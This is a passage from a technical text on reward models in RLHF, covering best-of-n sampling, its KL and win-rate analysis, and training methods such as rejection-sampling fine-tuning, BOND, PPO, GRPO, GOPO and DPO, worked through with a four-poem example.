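A stronger reply is that people's preferences overlap more than the objection implies. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on contractors whose choices were used in training and 69.6% on the others, so most of what the models learned also applied to new people. But all these people were contractors hired for the same project, and the prompts were mostly everyday requests. The result provides little evidence about preferences in politics, religion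 or poetry, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on cases where people disagree.

The score also depends on the prompt. If a user asks for a plain, cheerful poem about paperclips, a good reward model should put B above D, and the averaging does less harm. This helps only users who know what they want and say so.

Other researchers keep more of the information. *Safe RLHF* separated helpfulness from safety, and judges agreed more often on each than on an overall preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's quality as uncertain instead of fixed, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach. Reward models can also learn the preferences of individual users, though it is hard to tell which models do this well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of only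 0.26 with how well they picked the best of several answers, and 0.37 with how well they trained a policy. The two older tests in the comparison did worse.

Even with separate scores for the 55 and the 45, someone has to decide how much each group counts if everyone is going to use the same policy. The advantage of separate scores is that a person makes that decision openly, whereas with a single score it is made by default.

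For a poetry model, the objection seems right to me in substance, because differences of taste are much of what the judges are reporting.

A team can check how far this is true of its own data by recording who made each choice. If the same 45 people keep rejecting poems like D, they share a taste, and it may be worth training a second reward model on their choices. If the 45 are different people each time, the poems are probably close in quality.

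## Picking the best of n candidates when answering

Once a team has a reward model it trusts, it can put it to work without training the language model any further. Best-of-n sampling takes three steps:

1. The language model writes n answers to the user's prompt, each independent of the others.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The software returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

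Picking the best of n candidates requires generating and scoring n answers for every one the user sees. A service that handles a million prompts a day with n = 16 generates 16 million answers and discards 15 million. A server can generate the candidates in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait 16 times as long, but the batch takes as long as its slowest answer.

Picking the best of n candidates leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, so the team can change n from one prompt to the next or switch the method off. If people's preferences change, the team only has to update the reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. In *Rejection Sampling*, another chapter of the book on RLHF, Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

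### Which answer comes out

Suppose the model from the paperclip example writes four poems. The software returns B if at least one of them is B and none scores higher. A random candidate is A, C or B, and so scores no higher than B, 90% of the time. The probability that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. This includes batches with only A's and C's, which score lower than B. A random candidate is A or C 60% of the time, so the probability of such a batch is 0.6⁴, or 13.0%. Subtracting this from the first probability gives a 52.7% chance that the software returns B.

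The same reasoning works for any answer y. If F(y) is the chance that a random candidate scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

P(y is selected) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for a model with finitely many possible answers, no two of which have the same score. For the four poems it gives:

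| Poem | F⁻ | F | Chance with one candidate | Chance with best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 2.6% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 10.4% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 30% | 52.7% |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 34.4% |

Best-of-four raises the average score from 0.6 to about 1.27, compared with 1.08 after the earlier single training update. D is only slightly more common than after that update (34% against 32%). Most of the difference in average score comes from A, which the update left at 18% and best-of-four almost eliminates.

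Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the reward model gave D a score of 20 instead of 2, every chance in the table would stay the same. Exaggerated gaps between scores therefore don't affect which answer is picked, but ranking errors can.

### How far the answers drift

Although the model itself doesn't change, users see a different mix of answers, and the KL divergence can measure how different. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is

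KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, suppose the model has so many possible answers that it never repeats one. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given one. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies the chance of an answer at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over the selected answers. Among those answers, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

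Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For best-of-four it gives 0.64, while the true divergence for the poems is 0.58. The two differ because a model with few possible answers repeats itself, and a second copy of B adds nothing to a batch. With two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

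The formula is accurate when n times the probability of the selected answer is far below 1. That should hold for real poems, since a model seldom writes the same one twice, but it fails for questions with short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues tried "What is the capital of France?" on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the formula's estimate was already clearly too high at around 20 candidates. Papers that relied on the formula could have overstated, but not understated, how far best-of-n drifts.

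### How quickly the returns fall

There is a similar limit on how often best-of-n can beat a single answer from the same model. Draw n + 1 candidates, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. Each candidate is equally likely to be the best of the lot, so the opponent comes out on top once in n + 1 times, and best-of-n wins the rest:

win rate ≤ n/(n + 1).

Repeated answers lead to ties, which count as half a win and pull the true figure below the limit.

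This win rate counts the higher-scoring answer as the winner every time, but people are less predictable. The fictional judges preferred B to D 27 times out of 100, so the last column below uses their votes instead.

| n | Average score | Win rate by score | Limit, n/(n + 1) | Win rate with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 65% | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 1.27 | 78% | 80% | 64% |
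| 8 | 1.56 | 86% | 89% | 70% |
| 16 | 1.81 | 91% | 94% | 75% |
| 64 | 2.00 | 95% | 98% | 78% |

The first three extra candidates add 14 points to the win rate with the judges. Adding 48 more to go from 16 to 64 raises it by between 3 and 4 points. With 64 candidates, the software almost always returns D, and sampling more cannot raise the win rate further because some judges prefer another poem.

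### The trade between winning and drifting

Training can also raise the win rate while causing some drift. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest possible win rate for a given amount of drift. It multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(c·u), where u is again the share of the model's answers that score lower and c sets how much drift to allow. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead, but at equal KL divergence its win rate is within one percentage point of the highest possible. The gap is widest at n = 2.

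The proof assumes that the model never repeats an answer, but the result roughly holds even for a model that can write only four poems. In that case, best-of-four wins 77.9% of the time by score, while the ideal policy with the same drift would win 78.2%.

Best-of-n does less well if the goal is a high average score. The update rule from the earlier example, adjusted to drift as far as best-of-four, would give an average of 1.34 instead of 1.27. It favours D more strongly because D's lead over B is twice B's lead over C, while best-of-n ignores the size of these leads. Gui and colleagues defend the win rate because comparisons alone don't fix a scale for the scores, but they accept that it is the wrong measure when a narrow win and a large one should count differently. This limitation matters for poems, where one memorable piece may be worth several competent ones.

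All of this assumes that the reward model ranks answers correctly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) allows for ranking errors and bounds how far the true win rate of best-of-n can fall short of any better policy's. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain the kind of answer the better policy would give. The other part grows roughly in proportion to n times the reward model's error rate on random pairs, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

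They prove that, when n is tuned to balance the two, no other method limited to sampling and scoring can improve on best-of-n's guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. An earlier analysis by Huang and others in 2025 found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured average true reward. The two results are compatible, and which one is relevant again depends on whether the size of a win matters.

### Softening the choice

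The only setting in plain best-of-n is n, which must be a whole number. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a continuous setting, λ. The software still draws n candidates, but it picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes plain best-of-n. When λ is very large, every candidate has almost the same chance, so the user gets what is effectively an ordinary answer from the model.

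If a batch contains two As, a B and a D, and λ = 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The software then returns D 61% of the time, B 22% and one of the As 17%, whereas plain best-of-n would always return D.

As n grows with λ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the policy that gives the highest average score after subtracting a KL penalty of weight λ. For the poems with λ = 1, this is the policy the earlier update produced, but soft best-of-n approaches it without any training. The paper proves that the remaining gap, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the poems, its bound on the gap is 0.15 with four candidates and 0.04 with 16. A small λ requires many more candidates because the target policy then relies on the best answers, which must first appear among the candidates.

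Unlike plain best-of-n, the soft version depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a team that replaces its reward model has to tune λ again.

Softening also limits the damage from a poor reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, had a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and used another language model to judge the selected answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n did worse when n was large, and the soft version declined less. In their theoretical analysis, plain best-of-n does better when the reward model is accurate.

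Sriraman and Block propose a simpler alternative, picking at random from the top fraction of the batch. With 64 candidates and a fraction of one eighth, the software would return one of the top eight at random. Drawing more candidates makes the top eighth more representative without making the selection more extreme, so the harm from the reward model's errors stops growing with n. The team still has to choose the fraction.

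### Measured gains

In the best-known test with human judges, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They started with about 6,000 human demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. They then compared two ways of using the reward model, one of which was best-of-n. They call it "rejection sampling", a name Lambert reserves for fine-tuning a model on the selected answers.

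The 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers beat its single answers 68% of the time. Answers from reinforcement learning with the same reward model beat those single answers 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. The best-of-64 answers beat the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and hired new judges who had not seen their detailed instructions.

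The 68% win rate is well below the theoretical limit of 98%, which could be reached only if the answer the reward model scored highest always won. Disagreement among judges lowers the win rate even when the reward model is perfect, as with the poems, and WebGPT's reward model also made mistakes.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 selection beat reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites and assess what it had found with hindsight. The reward model had mostly learned from answers by models trained on demonstrations, with or without selection, so it may have been less reliable on answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. Best-of-64 used more compute per question, too, since each candidate involved its own browsing session of up to 100 actions. So the result doesn't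 show that selection is generally a better use of a reward model than reinforcement learning.

The researchers also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing per answer between a larger model and more candidates. Efficient combinations included 4 candidates from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from the largest. Some selection usually made better use of the computing than none, but too much wasted it.

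*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested small models on two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, and found that best-of-3 and best-of-5 often did worse than a single answer. This would be impossible with a perfect ranking, so the problem is in how the answers were selected.

A team can't detect such a failure from the reward model's own score, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score in a batch. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. A team should therefore choose n using human judgements or questions with known answers. It can sample 64 candidates per prompt once, store them, and reuse them to test every smaller n.

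### Varying n with the prompt

A fixed n wastes computation on prompts where an early candidate is already excellent. One remedy is to keep sampling only until a candidate scores high enough. In the poem example, if the software stops at the first poem that scores at least 1, it returns B 75% of the time and D 25%. The average score is 1.25, almost as high as best-of-four's 1.27, and it takes an average of 2.5 candidates instead of four.

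Stopping at a threshold saves computation but causes more drift. The KL divergence is 0.92, compared with 0.58 for best-of-four, because the rule removes A and C completely. Beirami and colleagues found more generally that stopping at a threshold raises the score with less computation, but best-of-n gives a better win rate for the same drift.

Stopping rules have two practical problems. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so one threshold won't suit every prompt. Sampling candidates one at a time is also slow when a server could generate them all at once.

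Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, published in November, address both. Their method draws one batch and then at most one more. After the first batch, it estimates u, the share of the model's possible answers that the best candidate so far would beat. This puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1. The expected gain in u from N more candidates is

N/(N + 1) − u + uᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1).

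If the best candidate so far beats 80% of the model's answers, drawing eight more should raise that figure by about 10 percentage points, compared with less than one point if it beats 95%. The software draws a second batch only if the expected gain justifies the predicted computing and waiting time, and it chooses the batch's size in the same way. If the first batch is slow, the server is probably busy, so the software is less likely to draw another.

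Jacobson and colleagues tested this on stored answers from four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored by three reward models. Their method needed 10.1% fewer generations than best-of-40 to match the average rank of its answers, when waiting time was ignored. With perfect knowledge of u, the reduction would have been 25%, so much of the possible gain is lost in estimating u from a few scores. Sampling one answer at a time with perfect knowledge of u could reduce generations by almost 49%, but the waits would be long.

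When waiting also has a cost, the saving in generations and time combined depends heavily on the server:

| How a batch's waiting time depends on its size | One second costs as much as 10 generations | One second costs as much as 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Half of it grows with size | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| All of it grows with size | 14.0% | 28.2% |

According to the paper, a typical server should fall between the extremes, so the middle row is the most relevant. Even that result depends on favourable assumptions, since the simulated waiting times varied widely and carried over perfectly from the first batch to the second. For now, a saving of a few per cent may not justify the extra complexity on a busy service, though a team that generates answers overnight could expect closer to 10%.

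Other methods decide earlier how to allocate computation. Jacobson and colleagues' method predicts from the prompt how much extra samples will help, and divides a fixed budget among many prompts accordingly. Speculative Rejection abandons weak candidates before they are finished. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* also sets a budget for each prompt. On MATH, it raised the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-mini, to 57.8%, compared with 41.5% for a rival way of allocating samples. But it used 7.1 samples per problem and the rival only 2.6, so the comparison is weak evidence of which one uses its samples better. Compared with always drawing eight samples, it used 11% fewer on MATH and just over 1% fewer on GSM8K.

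Any rule that keeps sampling until an answer passes is riskiest on hard prompts. Suppose every answer the model can write to a certain prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly passes 2% of them. The chance that at least one passes is 8% with four candidates and 73% with 64. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) identifies this problem and proposes drawing small batches in a loop, with a threshold that changes between batches to control the risk of a false acceptance.

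## Training the model on the ranked candidates

Best-of-n generates and scores several candidates for every request. Training lets a team do this once, update the model's parameters using the scores, and then generate only one sample per answer. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as performing the selection during training instead of for every input.

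### The common goal

Most of the training methods aim at the same target. They look for the policy π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of drift. The best possible policy, π*, takes each answer's starting chance, multiplies it by e^(score/β) and rescales:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the chances add up to 1.

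The proof takes three steps. First, both parts of the goal are averages over answers drawn from π, so the goal is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Next, taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the goal makes π_ref cancel and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

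The first poem update was this solution with β = 1. Other values give:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 35% | 18% | 19% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 14% | 32% | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 26% | 6% | 63% | 1.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.1, the model almost always writes poem D. This is the best policy if the scores are exactly right and variety doesn't matter.

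For a real model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute π* and copy it into the parameters. The methods approximate π* in different ways, and some train toward a slightly different target.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simplest method trains the model on its own best answers:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Lambert notes that reusing the prompts from supervised fine-tuning is easiest but can lead to overfitting.
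2. Have the model write N candidates for each prompt.
3. Score the candidates with the reward model and keep the best.
4. Run supervised fine-tuning on the answers kept, with the same loss as for human demonstrations.

"The best" can mean the top candidate for each prompt or the top candidates overall. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts that have four candidates each. Taking the best per prompt keeps answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best overall replaces the 0.6 answer with the third prompt's second-best answer, which scored 0.7, so the model doesn't train on any answer to the fifth prompt.

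Choosing the highest-scoring answers overall makes sense if a low top score means that every answer to the prompt was poor. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so this method could train the model mostly on prompts whose answers get high scores regardless of quality. Choosing the best answer to each prompt is the safer default, perhaps with a separate check to remove any that are too poor to send to a user.

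As a control that requires few extra resources, Lambert also suggests training a second copy of the model on candidates picked at random from the same batches. If the copy trained on the top-scoring answers is no better than this control, either the reward model or the candidates provided no useful training signal.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure over several rounds. They started with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, which they had fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's public dialogue data. In each round, LLaMA wrote K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best ones, and LLaMA was trained on those. The average reward score on new prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8 and to 2.33 with K = 32. Quadrupling the candidates added little to the final score but cut the number of rounds from 15–18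 to 10–12.

Seven people compared the K = 32 model with two models trained by PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used. On 100 prompts, it won 66 and lost 14 against one PPO model, and won 44 and lost 32 against the other. The comparison probably overstates RAFT's advantage. The team was short of memory, so it trained only a small set of added parameters with PPO, while RAFT changed the whole model. RAFT's answers were also more than a fifth longer, and the judges may have preferred them for their length.

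Repeated selection has no natural stopping point. If the four-poem model learned to imitate its best-of-four winners perfectly, D's chance would rise from 10% to 34% after one round, 81% after two and 99.9% after three. To limit how far the model moves, Dong and colleagues suggest subtracting a KL penalty from each candidate's score before ranking. In their tests, the penalty kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the score somewhat, but made little difference to fluency or variety, so they left it optional.

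### Llama 2

Meta used the method on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat models, each trained as new comparisons came in. The collection eventually reached 1.4 million comparisons. Up to the fourth model, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate answers. The smaller models were trained on its top-ranked answers, which were better examples than they could have produced themselves. Dong and colleagues had tried this on a small scale. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 when trained on LLaMA-7B's top-ranked answers and 0.21 when trained on its own.

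The third version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, each version had trained only on top-ranked answers from the version before it, so the model could lose a skill that few of those answers showed. Meta started mixing in the top answers from all earlier versions and reports that this largely fixed the problem, although it gives no figures. A team that trains a model on its own top-ranked answers can guard against this with little extra work by keeping those from earlier versions in the training data.

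Training also changed the best sampling temperature. For one model that had already been through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 produced the highest-scoring candidates in batches of 10 to 100. A temperature tuned for the starting model may therefore produce too little variety after a few rounds of training.

Meta was still selecting answers this way a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 candidates per prompt from the best model of the previous round. The selected answers went into the data for the next round of supervised fine-tuning.

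### Distilling best-of-n into the model

Fine-tuning on winners teaches a model to produce, in one attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-n would have picked. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, makes this the explicit goal by training the policy to match the best-of-n distribution over answers. For n = 4, a perfectly trained poem model would write B 53% of the time and D 34%, using only one sample per answer.

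KL divergence can measure the match between the policy and best-of-n in either direction. Minimising KL(best-of-n ‖ policy) amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winners, as in RAFT and Llama 2. It penalises the policy for leaving out answers that best-of-n often returns, but does less to stop it writing others. Minimising KL(policy ‖ best-of-n) uses the policy's own samples and penalises answers that best-of-n would rarely return, but it can narrow the policy to a few answers. BOND weights the two equally. On a summarisation task, this equal weighting reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did poorly on the other.

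Sessa and colleagues also show that, apart from a correction for repeated answers, best-of-n is the optimal policy for the common goal when β = 1/(n − 1) and each answer's score is replaced by log F, where F is the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than that answer. A larger n therefore acts like a smaller β. For the poems, log F is −0.92 for A, −0.51 for C, −0.11 for B and 0 for D. The gap between A and C is almost four times the gap between B and D, even though D was a full point above B in the judges' votes and C was only half a point above A. Best-of-n is therefore much better at rejecting bad poems than at favouring an outstanding poem over a decent one.

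Estimating F well takes many samples per prompt, but J-BOND, the practical version of the algorithm, uses only three. Two come from an older copy of the policy and one from the policy itself. The policy learns to imitate the better of the older copy's two answers. The policy's own answer receives a penalty of log 16, about 2.77, if it scored below both of them, and no penalty otherwise. On average, these penalties are close to log F. At the start of training, the averages would be −1.00 for A, −0.44 for C, −0.03 for B and 0 for D.

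The older copy is slowly updated toward the policy, so the training target keeps changing. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original, the next step is equivalent to best-of-8, and so on. The team therefore has to decide when to stop training instead of choosing n.

On a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, J-BOND reached higher scores at the same drift than REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, run with any of four values of β. The scores came from the reward model, so the comparison shows that J-BOND is an efficient optimiser, but not whether people would prefer its answers at equal drift. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models.

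### Policy gradients and PPO

Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, also learn from candidates that lose. For each sampled answer, they calculate an advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. They change the parameters to make the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size. The four-poem model's average score is 0.6, so D starts with an advantage of 1.4, B of 0.4, C of −0.1 and A of −0.6.

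PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, dates from 2017. In RLHF it usually runs as follows:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A value model, usually about as large as the policy, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the text. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward gives the advantage.
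4. The program updates the policy with a limit on how far any token's probability can usefully move. It also updates the value model, and the policy writes new answers.

With ρ for a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A for the advantage, step 4 maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The clip function keeps ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once it rises to 0.12 in a good answer or falls to 0.08 in a bad one. The limit matters because a handful of samples is weak evidence, so one lucky score shouldn't change the model much.

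Meta trained Llama 2 with ε = 0.2, batches of 512 and between 200 and 400 iterations. Each iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so training took about 18 to 37 hours. Meta used two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was based on the safety score if the prompt had been flagged as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise.

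Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These values are much smaller than those in the poem table, but they multiply the divergence of a whole answer, which adds up over its tokens. A 200-token answer that diverges by 0.05 per token has a total divergence of 10, so a β of 0.01 lowers its reward by 0.1 points. Values of β from different projects aren't directly comparable, because each reward model has its own scale.

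PPO's weak point is its value model, which requires a lot of memory and computation, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The paper also describes the value model as hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

### GRPO: scoring a candidate against its own group

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a way to do without it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the value model's prediction. Each answer's advantage is

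(score − group average) / group standard deviation,

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. The clipping works as in PPO. The KL penalty goes directly into the loss instead of being taken off the reward.

Suppose a group contains one of each poem, with scores of 0, 1, 0.5 and 2. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so the advantages are:

- A: (0 − 0.875) / 0.74 = −1.18
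- B: (1 − 0.875) / 0.74 = 0.17
- C: (0.5 − 0.875) / 0.74 = −0.51
- D: (2 − 0.875) / 0.74 = 1.52

The update raises D strongly and B slightly, and lowers the other two.

A poem's advantage depends on the other poems in its group. In a group of two As, a B and a C, B's advantage is 1.51, about nine times what it was in the group with D. In a group of three As and a C, the clumsy C gets 1.73, more than D got as the best of four different poems. Such chance effects partly cancel out over many groups, since a C's group includes at least one B or D 78% of the time. A larger group also gives a steadier average. When all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

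*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. Training its 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 school and competition problems raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) later described using GRPO beyond mathematics, on prompts that included writing and role-playing.

Lambert points out that GRPO needs less memory than PPO. It keeps two copies of the language model, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs a third for the value model. But GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt, so generating text takes longer.

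### Using ranks instead of scores

GRPO was a natural fit for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and the size of the reward isn't in doubt. With a poem, the size of the gap between two scores is the reward model's least reliable output. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, published in February, keep only the order. The best candidate in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are spaced evenly between them:

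advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4 / (group size − 1).

| Poem | Score | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1.52 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.67 |
| A | 0 | −1.18 | −2 |

If a faulty reward model gave D a score of 20, GRPO would give the other three answers advantages of about −0.6 each, with almost no difference between A and B. GOPO's advantages would stay the same. But GOPO also spreads the advantages of eight almost identical answers over the full range from −2 to 2, so it can train the model strongly on meaningless differences.

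Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with eight candidates per prompt. GPT-5 then compared the two methods' outputs after the same number of training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on open-ended chat. It also reached GRPO's best reward on new prompts in about half as many steps.

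Some of GOPO's speed comes from taking bigger steps. In the paper's analysis, GOPO's average squared advantage with eight candidates is 1.7 times GRPO's, and GOPO drifts from the reference model faster. GRPO with a higher learning rate might therefore have closed part of the gap. On summaries from the 4-billion-parameter model, the win rates at the end of training were between 49% and 54%, which suggests that GRPO was catching up. Comparing the two methods at equal drift would show how much the ranks contribute.

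Another reason to hesitate about using GOPO for poetry is that, like best-of-n, it ignores how much higher D scored than B. GRPO uses that difference.

### DPO: training directly on pairs

To train directly on comparisons, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the score:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

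Any policy can therefore be read as a scoring rule, which gives a high score to answers it has made more likely than the reference model did. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the troublesome Z cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

Suppose a judge preferred D to A, and β = 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Training then raises D from 10% to 20% and lowers A from 40% to 30%. D's ratio is now 2 and A's is 0.75. The difference between their logarithms is 0.98, σ(0.98) is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.32. With β = 0.1, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.65, so training would keep raising D's probability relative to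 A's.

Training gives a pair of answers the most weight when the model, used to score them, ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting essential, because the model could degenerate without it.

The loss depends only on the quotient of the two ratios, so training can reduce it even while making D, the preferred poem, less likely. Suppose training lowers D from 10% to 8% and A from 40% to 12%. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.3, their quotient is the same as before, and the loss is again 0.32. The 30 percentage points that D and A lost have gone to other poems. In the four-poem world these can only be B and C, but in a real model the probability may go to text that no judge has seen.

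A common remedy adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports that, in tests with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at β = 2, this term raised the average over six sets of mathematics problems from 42.8% to 46.3%. Raising β to 15 with the term still in place lowered the average to 37.7%, a larger change than adding the term had made.

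### A fixed set of pairs or fresh ones

In its original form, DPO trains on pairs collected beforehand. This reduces computation because the training program only has to calculate probabilities for existing text. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the pairs. If it didn't, they recommend first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers, so that the reference model's output is at least close to the answers in the pairs.

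Fresh sampling shows in the next batch where the missing 30 points went, which a fixed set of candidates does not. If the policy has started to write nonsense, some of the new candidates will be nonsense. The reward model will probably give them low scores, and the update will make them less likely. PPO, GRPO and J-BOND all have this feedback, but it is only as good as the reward model, which may give the nonsense high scores.

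DPO can also train on new candidates from the current policy, because its loss works with pairs from any source. A team can pause training periodically, sample new candidates from the current policy, have a reward model or a judge pick a winner and a loser for each prompt, and resume with the same loss. In the experiments with Reddit summaries, the two-stage method outperformed direct training because of this kind of refresh.

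### What each method does with the losers

| Method | Losing candidates | Models needed during the update | New samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Discarded | Policy | Once per round |
| J-BOND | Made less likely if they score below both of two older answers | Policy, older copy, reward model | Three per prompt |
| PPO | Made less likely if they score below the value model's prediction | Policy, reference, value model, reward model | Usually one per prompt |
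| GRPO and GOPO | Made less likely if they fall in the lower part of their group | Policy, reference, reward model | A group per prompt, often 8 to 64 |
| DPO | Made less likely relative to the winner | Policy, reference | None, unless the team refreshes the pairs |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the chosen answers, so it discards what the rejected ones show about what the model should stop writing. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, reports that further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a poorer one, made it better. The chosen answers were apparently no better than what the model could already write, but the contrast with the poorer ones was still useful for training.

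The contrast between chosen and rejected answers doesn't always help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) built pairs by taking every chosen answer from a larger Qwen3 model and every rejected one from the smallest. Across several small models and datasets, DPO on these pairs changed the average benchmark score by between −1.0% and +1.6%. When all the chosen answers come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, the policy can lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' styles apart.

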